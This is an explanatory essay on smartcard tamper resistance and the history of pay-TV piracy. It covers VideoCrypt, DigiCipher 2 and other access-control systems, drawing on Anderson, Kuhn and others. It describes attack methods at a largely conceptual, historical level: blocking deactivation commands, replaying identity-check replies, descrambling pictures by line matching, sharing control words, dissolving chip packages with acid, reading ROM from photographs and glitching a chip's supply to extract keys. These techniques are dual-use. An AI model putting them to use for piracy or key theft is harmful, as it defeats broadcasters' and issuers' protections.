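# Tamper-resistant smartcards, pay-TV piracy and the limits of hardware against its holder

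## What a smartcard protects when its holder is the attacker

A smartcard is a plastic card with a single chip that contains a processor, memory and a serial connection. It draws its power from the machine that reads it. Engineers in France developed the idea between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. From the late 1980s, smartcards were widely used as SIMs in GSM mobile phones and as subscriber cards in satellite television. Banks in France and South Africa adopted them in 1994, followed by banks in the rest of Europe from 2003 and in the United States from about 2015. This history comes from Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020), which puts the number of such single-chip devices in the billions.

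In each of these uses, the issuer puts a secret on the chip, normally a cryptographic key, and gives the chip to somebody who should be able to use the secret but not read or copy it. Most people with a SIM or a bank card have little reason to try copying it, since the key is for their own account, but satellite broadcasters gave their cards to people with a strong reason to do so. Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999) report in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* that pirates had by then reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay-TV since about 1994. The pirates sold clone cards that ran a copy of the genuine card's secret algorithm.

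Pay-TV became a long public test of whether hardware could resist its holder, meaning the person, organisation or machine that physically possesses a device and can work on it unsupervised. The definition includes machines because the extreme case is a holder with unlimited time, such as generations of self-copying space probes carrying instructions their designers wanted to lock.

### The parts of the chip

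The chip is a complete computer on one piece of silicon, at most about 25 square millimetres in area because a larger piece is more likely to break when the card bends. Its processor carries out instructions one after another, and in the typical card of the 1990s it handled eight bits at a time. The program is stored in ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently. The card can rewrite EEPROM, which keeps its contents without power and stores each bit as the presence or absence of a few hundred electrons on a tiny insulated conductor called the floating gate. RAM holds intermediate results while the card is working and loses them when the power goes off. The bus, a set of usually more than twenty parallel wires, carries addresses and data between the processor and the memories.

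A smartcard stores its keys in the EEPROM, along with data such as the account number, the count of wrong PIN attempts and any stored credit. All of this differs from card to card or changes during the card's life, and it must persist when the card has no power. Kömmerling and Kuhn note that the ROM usually contains no keys, but it does contain the routines that use them. In a simple design, the processor must fetch a key from the EEPROM over the bus before using it, so the key is briefly present as voltages on wires that an attacker can find with a good microscope.

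The card has no battery because the credit-card format leaves no room for one. Its only connections are for power, reset, a clock signal and the serial line, and whoever owns the reader controls all of them and can raise or lower the voltage, alter the clock or cut the power at any instant. Later chips generate their own internal clock, partly for this reason. Between uses the card has no power, so somebody can cut, etch or photograph it while none of its circuits are running to detect the damage.

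### From the satellite to the screen

Conditional access is the system that lets only a broadcaster's paying subscribers descramble a channel. The European Broadcasting Union's reference design, *Functional model of a conditional access system* (1995), divides it into scrambling, which makes the picture and sound unintelligible, and encryption, which protects the keys sent with the scrambled signal. Scrambling alone gives little protection, because if every receiver contains the same descrambler and nothing else, anyone who owns a receiver can watch for ever.

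So the descrambler needs a key, the control word, which the broadcaster replaces every few seconds. The EBU gave its typical length as 60 bits and its lifetime as 2 to 10 seconds. The control word travels over the air in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts it travels over the air as well, encrypted in its turn. In the notation of the ITU's *Conditional-access systems for digital broadcasting* (2016), a recommendation from the UN's telecommunication agency, with E(K, x) for "x encrypted under key K", the broadcaster sends:

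- the programme, as E(Ks, programme), where Ks is the control word;
- a control message, E(Kw, Ks), many times a minute, where Kw is a work key that lasts much longer;
- a management message, E(Km, Kw), now and then, where Km is a master key already stored in the receiving equipment, typically on the card.

In the customer's home, the steps run in reverse. The set-top box picks the messages out of the signal and passes them to the card. The card uses Km to recover Kw, uses Kw to recover Ks, and returns Ks to the box, which descrambles the picture. The box does the descrambling because a smartcard's serial line is far too slow to carry video. Management messages also carry subscription commands. When a customer pays or stops paying, the operator's billing system triggers a message that switches that card, or a group of cards, on or off. VideoCrypt, the analogue system at the centre of much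 early piracy, scrambled the picture differently but also relied on a card for short-lived keys.

A satellite sends the same signal to everyone, so all paying households need the same control word at the same time. A thief who obtains one control word can watch for a few seconds. With the work key he can watch until the operator changes it, and with the master key and the card's algorithms he can also obtain each new work key. The card therefore protects the long-lived keys and algorithms used to obtain control words.

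The EBU did not expect the card to protect it perfectly. Its stated aim was to make piracy difficult or uneconomic enough to keep evasion small, and it listed two ways to recover from a break. The operator could issue new cards, a card swap, or could send a countermeasure broadcast, a signal that disables pirate cards. (Pirates called the broadcast an ECM, for electronic countermeasure. In the digital standards the same letters mean entitlement control message, the ordinary message that carries the control word.)

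### Possession

Textbook cryptography usually assumes that two parties keep their keys safe and the attacker sits between them. In pay-TV, the attacker is the customer receiving the signal. Anderson (2001), in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, described this in terms of mutual mistrust, since the customer has the master key on his own premises and the operator does not trust him with it. A better cipher does not solve this problem, because a customer who can read the key out of the chip does not need to break the cipher.

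Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, held that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Their example of a device that denies opponents such access is the VISA security module, which banks used to generate and verify cash-machine PINs. It was essentially a safe with a microcomputer inside. Opening the lid triggered switches that cut power to the key memory, erasing the keys. The opponents were the bank's own programmers, who could use the module but were not supposed to know customers' PINs.

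The module's box was not especially strong, and a service engineer could disable the lid switches on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the module in a computer room under observation and closely controlled service visits. Anderson is less comfortable with this in his textbook chapter, since the guard who accompanies an engineer seldom understands what the engineer is doing.

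A pay-TV card is not kept in a guarded room, so its holder can work on it every evening for a year, and if he ruins it he can get another. Anderson and Kuhn stressed that the attacker has many copies of the device to experiment on. They said the same of SIMs, remote car locks and prepayment tokens for electricity meters. The motive for an attack is much stronger for some of these devices than for others. Anderson writes that hacking his own SIM would only let him charge calls to his own account. A television pirate had a product to sell, and some of his buyers had no lawful alternative, because operators often bought film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell cards elsewhere in the satellite's footprint.

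For years the card industry had no need to take this threat seriously. When Anderson worked as a banker in 1986, a salesman assured him that smartcards were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. Industry executives later told him that until about 1995 none of their customers would pay for serious security. The industry had relied on small chips, obscure designs and the scarcity of chip-testing tools.

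### Resistance, evidence and erasure

Tamper resistance makes it expensive or slow to extract secrets from a device or change its behaviour. Tamper evidence shows afterwards that someone has interfered with the device, like the button on a jam-jar lid that pops up once the seal is broken. Zeroisation means that the device erases its own secrets when it detects an attack. One precursor was the Russian one-time pad printed on cellulose nitrate, which burned furiously if lit.

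Whether a system mainly needs tamper evidence or tamper resistance depends on who loses when the secret gets out. Kömmerling and Kuhn argue that evidence is the main concern for bank cards and digital signatures, because the legitimate owner already has all the access that the keys provide, and the bank can revoke the keys if he notices an attack on his card. In pay-TV, evidence is almost useless because the only person who could notice the damage is the attacker, so the broadcaster needs resistance. Zeroisation, which erases the keys when the device detects an attack, would also help, but it requires power at that moment. A bank's module has a battery for this. A smartcard does not, so its holder can disable the erasing circuit while the chip is unpowered and only then switch it on.

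Researchers sort attacks on smartcards by how far the attacker has to go into the device. An invasive attack touches the chip's circuits, for example with fine needles on the bus. It takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory, but it requires little prior knowledge and works in much the same way on many products. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed and works through the contacts or by measuring effects of the chip's operation, such as variations in the current it draws. It takes detailed knowledge to prepare, but the attacker can then usually repeat it within seconds on another card of the same type. Pirates commonly opened a few chips to learn how they worked, then used that knowledge to design a quick, cheap non-invasive attack. Around 2002, Ross Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Sergei Skorobogatov added a semi-invasive class for attacks that open the package but leave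 the circuits untouched.

A bank has more to fear from a fast non-invasive attack, because a crooked shop could run it inside a card reader without the customer noticing. For a broadcaster, a slow laboratory attack can be bad enough if all its cards share a global secret, meaning a key or algorithm common to every device, because opening one card then breaks the whole system. Anderson's textbook chapter notes that breaking one bank card lets a thief loot one account, while pay-TV cards often share a universal key, so breaking one lets a pirate make as many counterfeits as he can sell. If a laboratory charges $100,000 to open a card and the pirate sells 10,000 clones, the attack adds $10 to the cost of each.

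### Checks and withheld inputs

Locks also differ in how much protection remains after someone removes them. A check is a lock that only decides yes or no. The login screen of a laptop with an unencrypted disk is a check, so anyone who moves the disk to another computer can read all of it without the password. A withheld input is something the device needs but does not contain, such as the passphrase for an encrypted disk. If the passphrase is good, moving the disk to another computer yields only noise, because there is no decision to skip and the passphrase is in the owner's head.

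The set-top box lacks the control word until the card supplies it, so tampering with the box alone will not produce a picture. The card's own protection depends on which keys it holds. The ITU's recommendation describes a security function that tests conditions, such as whether today's date falls within the subscription, and supplies the scrambling key if they hold. If the card already contains everything it needs to compute that key, an attacker can get the key by making the chip skip one instruction. If the operator instead stops sending new work keys to customers whose subscriptions have lapsed, their cards can't compute the key, at least until somebody extracts the same work keys from a paying customer's card.

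A designer can easily end up relying on a check instead of withholding an input the card needs, as happened with one generation of pay-TV cards. To force pirates to copy hardware as well as software, the industry added a separate cryptographic chip inside the card. That chip always computed the key for the current video and passed it to the processor, which then checked whether to release it. Pirates got the key by tapping the wire between the two chips.

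### Three classes of attacker

Anderson and Kuhn roughly classified attackers using a scale that IBM engineers had published in 1991 in an article on the company's own security products. Class I attackers are clever outsiders. They are often very intelligent but may know too little about the system. They have only moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses instead of creating new ones. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system and often very good instruments. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, including class II attackers, and design sophisticated attacks with the most advanced tools.

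Anderson and Kuhn used the scale to classify the attacker that a given break had required. Amateur pay-TV hackers and students counted as class I. So did Kuhn when he defeated a security chip that a European signals agency had called the most secure on general sale, using about $300 of equipment in a student laboratory. Their example of a clear class III threat came from nuclear weapons, whose designers have to plan for attacks by rogue states with commandos and suborned military staff.

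The boundaries between the classes were already blurred in 1996, since students sometimes got to use professional semiconductor equipment for a project. By 2020 Anderson thought the scale "a bit dated". Class I attackers now rent class III tools. A focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material on a chip at nanometre scale, costs about a hundred dollars an hour. Class III has also grown to include commercial competitors and university teams, and Anderson counted his own group among them. Its members had trained in mathematics, physics, software and banking, and friendly manufacturers sent them rivals' chips to break.

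## VideoCrypt and the attacks that left the card intact

The British satellite broadcaster Sky scrambled its channels with VideoCrypt from 1989 until it ended analogue broadcasts on 1 October 2001. VideoCrypt came from News Datacom, which, like Sky, belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. The picture travelled as an analogue signal, while a smartcard handled the keys and subscriptions digitally. Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020) explains this split by cost. Scrambling video took complex hardware, which manufacturers could build into a long-lived, mass-produced chip, and the secrets went into a cheap card that the operator could replace after a break. Pirates opened VideoCrypt cards, but viewers also found many ways round the system without tampering with the card's chip.

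### From the broadcast message to the picture

The scrambler left the sound alone and worked on the picture one line at a time. It cut each line at one of 256 points and sent the two pieces in the opposite order, so a line of ten pixels, 0123456789, might go out as 4567890123. To restore the picture, the decoder (Sky's set-top box) needed only enough memory for a single line, which was near the limit of a low-cost chip in 1990.

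The cut point changed from line to line. Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, and his later slides *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describe how the decoder found it:

1. Several times a second, a computer at the station put a 32-byte message into the invisible lines at the top of the television signal, much as teletext does.
2. The decoder corrected any transmission errors and passed every message to the card.
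3. About one message in five carried a flag telling the decoder to request an answer. The card ran that message through a secret hash function, a calculation that condenses its input into a short value, and returned 60 bits. This was the control word, and a new one came about every 2.5 seconds.
4. The decoder combined the control word with a frame counter to seed a pseudo-random number generator, which produced the cut points for that frame.

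The station ran the same calculation, so both ends got the same cut points. Unlike the digital systems described earlier, VideoCrypt never transmitted the control word, even encrypted, because every card could compute it from the message.

The hash in Sky's 07 series of cards kept eight bytes of running state. It mixed in the first 27 bytes of the message one at a time, using a secret 32-byte table. It then compared the next four bytes, a signature showing that the message came from the station, with values from the state. If they matched, the card ran 64 more rounds to produce the control word; otherwise it returned an answer of almost all zeros.

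The signature mattered because the same messages carried subscription commands. In the 07 and 09 series, one message could address up to 16 cards with similar numbers and switch a channel, or the whole card, on or off. Without the signature, holders could have written their own activation commands or fed the card chosen inputs to study the hash. Guessing the four-byte signature was impractical, because trying all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values over the card's 9,600-bit-a-second serial line would have taken more than five years for a single message.

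Cohen and Hashkes presented uniformity as an advantage in their VideoCrypt patent, *System for controlling access to broadcast transmissions*. The decoders held no cryptographic secrets, every card performed identical operations, and a subscriber could take his card to a neighbour's house and watch there. News Datacom could therefore change all its secrets by posting new cards. But the hash and its table were also a global secret, and every card in the country gave the same answer at the same moment.

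### Cancellations that never took effect

Anderson puts the capacity of such a channel at about ten messages a second. At that rate, sending an individual message to each of five million subscribers would have taken nearly six days, or about nine hours if every message addressed the maximum of 16 cards and nothing else needed sending. Operators therefore mostly sent messages to switch off people who had stopped paying, instead of regularly renewing each paying customer's permission. A card that received no such message went on working. In the terms used earlier, permission was a check, because it was a setting stored on a card that could already compute the control word.

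Changing that setting meant writing to the card's EEPROM, and erasing an EEPROM cell takes more than the 5 volts that run the processor. Early cards drew the programming voltage from the decoder through a separate contact. Anderson and Kuhn describe how subscribers used this. Cards arrived enabled for every channel, and broadcast commands then turned off the channels the customer had not bought. People stuck tape over the contact, or fitted a diode inside the decoder to hold the voltage down, so that the commands could not change the memory. They could then cancel their subscriptions and keep watching.

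Later pay-TV cards generated the programming voltage on the chip from the ordinary supply, which prevented this attack. The same weakness showed up by accident in some card-operated public telephones. If the contact inside the telephone was dirty or bent, the telephone might fail to deduct credit from anybody's card.

Other subscribers stopped the command before it reached the card. *TV-Crypt Terminology and Introductory Literature* (Kuhn, 1999) defines a blocker as a device between card and decoder that inspects the traffic and interrupts or alters any message that would deactivate the card. One version, which hobbyists called the Kentucky Fried Chip, put the filter inside the decoder by replacing the microcontroller that communicated with the card.

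A blocker has to recognise the messages meant for its own card. VideoCrypt masked the command and the card number, but without a key. In the 07 and 09 series, the four masking bytes were calculated from a month code and a random byte, both sent unencrypted in the same message, so anyone who knew the short calculation could undo the masking. The signature let the card reject a forged message but not detect a missing one. When a blocker dropped a message, the viewer lost at most one control word, or a couple of seconds of picture.

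Withholding new keys from lapsed subscribers would defeat a blocker, because a cardholder gains nothing by blocking his own renewal. But VideoCrypt's channel carried only about 320 bytes a second to millions of cards, so renewing keys this way would have been slow.

### A length byte and an identity check

Every command from the decoder to the card began with a five-byte header whose last byte gave the number of data bytes to transfer. The genuine decoder used a fixed length for each command, such as 8 bytes for the control word and 25 for an on-screen message, but the 07 card's software sent back as many bytes as the header specified. A holder who replaced the decoder with a computer could raise the number and obtain up to 256 bytes, and the extra bytes seemed to come from the card's RAM.

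Kuhn found the same fault in cards from Sky New Zealand. He reported that the extra bytes gave some insight into the card software's data structures, but did not claim that they included the secret table. The programmers had left out a comparison that was never needed with the genuine decoder.

VideoCrypt also had a test to tell genuine cards from imitations. It used a protocol by the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, with which a card can prove that it holds a secret without revealing it. The issuer multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get a public number N = p·q, and keeps the primes to itself. Each card has a number V and a secret S such that S² = V mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate S from V without the primes. The test then runs as follows:

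1. The card sends V. It picks a random number R and sends X = R² mod N.
2. The decoder sends a challenge bit Q, either 0 or 1, which it has received from the broadcaster.
3. If Q = 0, the card replies with Y = R, and the decoder tests whether Y² = X mod N.
4. If Q = 1, the card replies with Y = R·S mod N, and the decoder tests whether Y² = X·V mod N.

The last test works because (R·S)² = R²·S² = X·V. An impostor without S can prepare for one value of Q. If he expects 0, he squares a number as the genuine card does. If he expects 1, he chooses Y first and sends X = Y²/V mod N. He cannot prepare both replies for the same X, because dividing one by the other would give him S. He therefore fails an unpredictable challenge half the time and passes ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts.

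All of this depends on a new R each time. Under the heading "How not to use the Fiat-Shamir ZKT", Kuhn's slides describe a pirate card that stored V, X and both replies, copied from any genuine card, and played them back. The decoder did not store earlier values of X, so it could not detect the repetition. A pirate can collect both replies for one X only if a genuine card uses the same R twice. He could then have worked out S from the two replies and run the protocol properly, but playback was much easier for a cheap microcontroller, since it took about 200 bytes of storage and no arithmetic on 512-bit numbers.

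Pirates did not need even this against the first generation of decoders, which accepted cards that gave wrong replies. Better arithmetic would not have made the test secure, because its result was only a yes or no inside the decoder and did not feed into the control word. Cohen and Hashkes placed the test in the decoder's Intel 8052 microcontroller, and Kuhn notes that anyone could read that chip's software and replace the chip with a reprogrammed one. Some replacement chips also computed the hash, so the decoder needed no card for those channels.

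### Finding the cut points in the picture

A viewer who could find the cut points from the scrambled picture would not need the control word. In *Videocrypt Cryptanalysis*, Kuhn (1994) published AntiSky, a program that did this without any information from a card, and demonstrated it on frames from an episode of *Star Trek* on Sky One.

AntiSky relied on neighbouring lines of a picture usually being almost identical. It compared each scrambled line, in every possible rotation, with the line above. For each rotation it multiplied every pixel by the pixel directly above and added up the products, then kept the rotation with the largest total. The fast Fourier transform, a mathematical shortcut, sped up these sums. Because each line was compared only with its neighbour, the work grew in proportion to the number of lines. With 256 candidate rotations for each of the roughly 288 lines in a half-frame,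 the program made about 74,000 comparisons, far fewer than the roughly billion billion possible control words.

The first pass left errors of up to about three pixels a line, which made the picture drift sideways, and it could not determine how far the top line had been rotated. A second pass fixed both problems. In a misaligned picture, the left and right margins meet somewhere in the middle and form a seam running down the screen. The program searched for the nearly vertical path from top to bottom with the sharpest contrast and rotated the lines until the seam lay at the edge.

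Many scenes contain other vertical edges, such as door frames, and early versions of AntiSky sometimes followed the wrong one. VideoCrypt never cut a line within about 12 per cent of the picture's edge, so the true seam could not lie close to any cut point. AntiSky solved the problem by ignoring edges that did.

AntiSky took about seven seconds to descramble a frame on a Sun workstation of the time. By keeping only one pixel in sixteen, Kuhn cut this to 0.2 seconds on his fastest machine, and he estimated that ten such machines could nearly keep up with live television. The result was black and white because the equipment that captured the frames had already spoiled the colour. The PAL colour system averages the colour of pairs of lines to hide transmission errors, and in a scrambled picture the paired lines do not match.

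William Steer later solved the colour problem by using regularities in the PAL signal to find the exact cut point. His program took four seconds per frame on a 233 MHz home computer. By 2000, according to Anderson, an ordinary PC could descramble the picture in real time.

Anderson also describes how the same line matching could help an attacker recover a key. EuroCrypt, a European standard of the same period, produced its scrambling sequence from two shift registers, circuits that step through a long series of bits. One register held 31 bits and the other 29, and some of the bits in the first selected which bit of the second came out next. Guessing the whole 60-bit key would take 2⁵⁹ attempts on average. An attacker could instead guess only the contents of the first register, which fixes where in the second register each observed output bit must have come from. The attacker could then reject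 the guess as soon as two outputs contradicted each other, leaving at most 2³¹ guesses, about two billion. Line matching supplied the top four bits or so of each scrambling byte, and the cryptanalysis recovered the rest. Anderson found this shortcut in 1985 but thought the computation would interest hobbyists more than the mass market.

In 1996 Kuhn did not consider image processing a practical way to watch television, because the equipment cost far more than a subscription and the picture was poor. A poor picture could still be good enough for intelligence work. In 2016 The Intercept published leaked documents about a British and American programme that had intercepted video from Israeli drones and fighter jets at a signals station in Cyprus. *Cryptanalysis of intercepted Israeli drone feeds* (samvartaka, 2016), a blog post on the leaked technical material, found that some of the drone video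 used the same cut-and-rotate scrambling as VideoCrypt. A training manual from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, recommended AntiSky for descrambling it. According to the manual, real-time descrambling needed considerable computing power, but analysts could recover single frames well enough to see what the drone was looking at.

According to samvartaka, no published work seems to have tested how well VideoCrypt's hash would withstand mathematical attack. The hash's strength did not matter to AntiSky, which worked out the cut points from the scrambled picture.

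### One card, many viewers

The control word was the same for everyone watching a channel, and it was only 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, or 24 bits a second. One genuine card could therefore serve any number of decoders if its answers reached them in time. A proposal to broadcast the answers by radio was named after John McCormac, who wrote a well-known book on pay-TV hacking. Kuhn's slides list real-time sharing by wire or radio as an old idea that nobody had carried out, but sharing the answers after a broadcast was common.

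A subscriber recorded the exchange between his card and the decoder during a popular programme and put it on the internet. Kuhn devised a file format for these recordings, the VideoCrypt Card Logfile or VCL, which stored 12 bytes for each control word, so an hour of television took about 17 kilobytes. People without a card recorded the scrambled programme on a video recorder, then connected the decoder between the recorder and the television, with a PC in place of the card. As the tape played, the PC supplied the answers from the file. The tape also held the station's messages, in the invisible lines, and the software used them to synchronise the file with the tape.

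If no subscriber had recorded the exchange, someone without a working card could log only the broadcast messages and send them to a subscriber, whose card would compute the answers later. This was risky for the subscriber, because certain correctly signed messages could destroy a genuine card. Kuhn warned card owners not to run anonymous files of this kind.

Kuhn originally wrote Season7, his program for playing back these logs, to make a PC act as a Sky card. He was in Germany, where Sky did not sell subscriptions, and he wanted to watch the seventh season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. He gave that version to about ten people in April 1994. It depended on the card's secret hash, which somebody had obtained in early 1993 along with those of several other stations. Kuhn did not know whether an employee of the manufacturer had leaked them or somebody had read a chip.

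Secrets could leak without anyone reading a chip. Anderson describes someone who recovered deleted files from a used computer's disk and found one pay-TV operator's entire subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts then wrote software that did everything the operator's card did, and some of it ignored commands to switch off.

Season7 stopped working as an emulator after Sky brought the series 10 card into use at the end of October 1995, because no one published the new card's hash and hobbyists could not update the program. Log files still worked because they contained the card's answers, so no one needed to know how the card had produced them. In *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* (2000), Kuhn called this one of the problems that VideoCrypt could not easily fix by exchanging cards. The decoder added nothing of its own to the exchange, and changing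 that would have meant replacing the decoders.

Log files did Sky little harm. They worked only after the broadcast and with a good recorder, the colours suffered slightly, and few viewers were willing to buy or build the adapter. Anderson calls them a minor nuisance to the industry. Decades later, a writer for the electronics site Hackaday who had tried Season7 with members of his radio club remembered it as a cumbersome and unreliable way to watch television. Pirates' paying customers wanted a card they could plug in and forget, and pirates needed the algorithm inside the genuine chip to make one. So commercial pirates kept opening chips to get it, while hobbyists exchanged files.

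### Digital television and the restreamed picture

Digital television removed several of these weaknesses. A block cipher now typically encrypts the entire compressed video stream, so the scrambled signal no longer contains neighbouring lines to match. But every viewer of a channel still needs the same control word at the same moment. According to Kuhn's slides, political disagreement had prevented a common access control system, so the European digital standards fixed a common scrambling algorithm and let cards from rival systems decrypt the same control words.

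Home internet connections then made live sharing easy. Software on a receiver with a genuine card sends each decrypted control word over the network to other receivers, which use it to descramble the channel. A control word in the original European standard is 64 bits long. Even if it changes every two seconds, a thousand viewers need only 32 kilobits of keys a second, plus message overhead. Some people formed groups in which each member contributed a subscription, while others charged for access to a server with several cards attached. In 2009 a man in Liverpool became the first person in Britain to be prosecuted for reselling such a service.

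Sharing removed viewers' reason to break the card. A Dutch reader commenting on the Hackaday article described programming his own cards in the early 2000s and later connecting to other people's sharing servers, which he found was no longer fun. He asked why anyone would hack a card when they could share it with friends.

Operators responded by changing control words more often, so that a slow connection would produce gaps in the picture, and by pairing each card with one receiver. A paired card encrypts the control word before sending it, and only its own receiver has the key to decrypt it, so a pirate who taps the connection between them gets nothing he can share. European broadcasters also adopted a newer scrambling algorithm with a 128-bit key. The longer key makes guessing harder but does not hinder sharing, since 128 bits every few seconds is still very little data to send.

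Pairing moves the secret from the card into the receiver's chip, but a pirate does not need to attack that chip either. He takes out an ordinary subscription, lets the genuine card and box descramble the programme, captures the decoded picture, compresses it again and streams it to his customers, who need no dish, decoder or card. The operator cannot withhold the control word from this box without cutting off a paying subscriber. Even if the cable to the television is encrypted, he can film the screen.

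Restreaming a picture at 5 megabits a second takes about 150,000 times as much data per viewer as sending the control words that would unlock it, so the method became practical only with cheap broadband. It has suited pirates since then because it works against any card, however well made, and a card swap interrupts it at most until the pirate's own replacement card arrives.

The operator can still find the subscription that feeds the stream and cancel it. One method is to hide a slightly different mark in each subscriber's picture, then look for the mark in the pirate's version. Users of VideoCrypt log files had a similar worry earlier, because a few unused bits in the card's answers might have identified whoever published the log. Kuhn recommended clearing those bits and using a "VCL voter", evidently a program that compared several people's logs. A restreamer with several subscriptions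 can similarly compare their pictures and remove whatever differs.

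## Opening a chip and reconstructing its circuit

Before a pirate could copy a genuine card's program, he had to learn how the chip was laid out. This work ruins chips, but cards of one type share the same circuit and usually the same ROM, so an attacker can destroy several expired cards to learn the design, then apply what he has learned to one card with live keys.

### Exposing the silicon

A smartcard's chip sits behind the metal contacts on a thin plastic plate of about a square centimetre. Fine gold or aluminium wires join the chip to the contacts, and a blob of epoxy resin covers the chip and wires.

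A chip can be removed from its package intact because some acids dissolve the resin without harming silicon, silicon oxide or gold. The aluminium wiring also survives because it immediately forms a protective oxide film. Using US$30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy, Anderson and Kuhn exposed a smartcard processor that remained fully functional. The procedure did not disturb the EEPROM in the pay-TV and telephone cards they tested. They thought it required only school chemistry, and several undergraduates had already reported success on a mailing list for amateur smartcard hackers. Even professional laboratories opened chips by hand when they had only a few to open.

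Kömmerling and Kuhn then glued the bare chip into a test package and attached new wires so they could run it under a microscope. The chip still had its passivation layer, a hard coating of silicon oxide or nitride that keeps out contamination. An attacker can photograph the circuit through this coating but has to pierce it to touch the chip's internal wires with needles. Some later chips also have a sensor mesh across the surface to detect this.

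### From photographs to a netlist

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. The bottom layer consists of diffusion areas, where the manufacturer has added traces of other elements, called dopants, to control how the silicon conducts. Strips of polysilicon, another form of silicon, cross these areas and form a transistor at each crossing. One or more layers of metal wiring lie above the polysilicon.

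Metal is opaque, so the attacker photographs the top layer, strips it off and photographs the layer beneath. Kömmerling and Kuhn assembled their photographs into mosaics several metres across. They preferred a confocal microscope, which blacks out anything out of focus and can show each depth in a different colour. With some experience, they could read such an image almost as easily as a circuit diagram.

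Chip designers make a circuit easier to reconstruct by using standard cells, ready-made layouts for common logic gates that they repeat across the chip. Once an attacker has worked out what one cell does, he can recognise every copy by its shape. He then follows the wires between the cells and produces a netlist, a list of gates and their connections, which a computer can simulate.

Pirates seldom needed the whole netlist. If the processor was a common type, they only had to find the bus and the few circuits they meant to interfere with. The bus is easy to spot because its lines cross the boundaries between the chip's large blocks and connect to each block through similar-looking circuits. Pay-TV designers later added their own cryptographic circuits, which forced attackers to reconstruct several thousand transistors. Even so, Kömmerling and Kuhn found that semi-automatic image processing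 could recover significant portions of a processor within a few days.

A group at Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory had already automated much of the work for larger chips. It etched away one layer at a time, took images and fed them to a PC, which cleaned up fuzzy outlines and identified common features. According to Anderson and Kuhn, the group reconstructed Intel's 80386, a processor used in many personal computers, in two weeks. The group usually needed about six specimens of a chip to get the result right, which would be a serious obstacle for anyone who had only one.

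### Reading the program

The factory builds the contents of ROM into the chip's structure, so an attacker can photograph them. In one common design, the presence or absence of a small diffusion connection represents each bit. The wiring above hides these connections, but once the attacker removes it, their outlines show the bits in rows and columns.

In other ROMs, the manufacturer stores bits by implanting extra dopant in some transistors, which changes the voltage at which they switch but not their outline. An attacker can make the implants visible with a stain that reacts differently with silicon depending on its doping. Kömmerling and Kuhn photographed the ROM of a smartcard processor in the MC68HC05 family after this treatment, and the zeros appeared as dark patches.

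Some manufacturers also scrambled the wiring between the memory and the processor, so that the bits left the memory in the wrong order and specific connections put them back in the right one. Kömmerling and Kuhn found an example in the ST16F48A chip. Its memory lines passed through a small grid on their way to the circuit that selected among them, and metal connections between layers joined each incoming line to a different outgoing one. Sixteen lines can be joined in about 21 trillion ways, but a photograph of the grid plainly showed the connections.

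This scrambling would have hindered someone who had only a list of bits. But an attacker who photographs the ROM can also photograph the wires next to it, and the chip must contain the correct order to work. Most of the scrambling that Kömmerling and Kuhn encountered in smartcards was a simple rearrangement of this kind.

Once the bits are in order, a disassembler translates them into a list of processor instructions. One enthusiast reconstructed several kilobytes of ROM by hand. The listing shows how the card handles commands, controls access and encrypts data, which an attacker needs to know to design a non-invasive attack. An EEPROM's contents are much harder to photograph because stored electric charge has no visible shape, so attackers normally read them from a running chip.

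### The DigiCipher 2 chip

Gerlinsky's *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?* (2016) documented an attack of this kind on DigiCipher 2, which was still protecting cable and satellite channels in millions of North American set-top boxes. As far as he knew, nobody had broken it since its introduction in the 1990s.

DigiCipher 2 used one chip soldered into the box to handle all the keys and descramble the broadcast, so it did not need a smartcard. The keys specific to each box existed only in battery-backed RAM. Cutting the power would erase them, so Gerlinsky first opened other chips to get the program.

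He stripped the layers several times until the bits of the 32-kilobyte ROM appeared as dots in his photographs. He wrote software to read the dots and checked the results by eye. Regular patterns in the dots suggested that the designers had not scrambled the memory, and a readable 1997 copyright notice confirmed the order of the bits. The processor was a 6502, the type used in the Apple II, so he could run the program in an existing simulator on his PC.

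He later obtained a perfect copy from a working chip and found that the photographic version had 105 wrong bits out of 262,144, an error rate of 0.04 per cent. He thought he had caught about half of the errors while studying the program, since a wrong bit often produced an instruction that made no sense. Errors in a cryptographic key can't be spotted this way, and a single wrong bit makes the key useless. The ROM contained some fixed keys for free previews, but it also contained a checksum over them, so he could confirm that he had read them correctly.

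For the paid channels, Gerlinsky needed the keys in RAM. He explained in a talk that December how he connected an external battery before removing the chip from its box, then briefly disturbed the chip's supply voltage. This glitch made the processor jump to code he had placed in memory, which read out the keys. A box subscribed to any one of a provider's channels held the key that led to all of them.

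The manufacturer had also modified the chip's decryption circuit, and Gerlinsky considered reconstructing it gate by gate but found a faster way. He guessed that a modification fast and simple enough for the job would just flip certain bits of the key. He gave the chip known data to decrypt and wrote a program to search for flips that produced the same output. The program found the first matches within seconds and all 23 patterns in a couple of days.

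His microscope, camera and scanning stage cost about $10,000, though he thought a microscope costing $1,000 to $2,000 would have been enough for a chip of that age. Used boxes cost about $20. He used two or three chips to develop the opening and stripping process and three or four more to develop the glitch. He did most of the work over about two years, a few weeks at a time. The design was almost 20 years old by then, so the result is weak evidence of how long a new chip would resist attack.

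### Disguised gates

A designer can try to mislead an attacker who identifies gates by their shape in photographs. Anderson and Kuhn had heard of features that looked like transistors but were only connections, and of gates that appeared to have three inputs but responded to only two. An attacker fooled by these features would produce a netlist that looked complete, but a copy made from it would not work properly.

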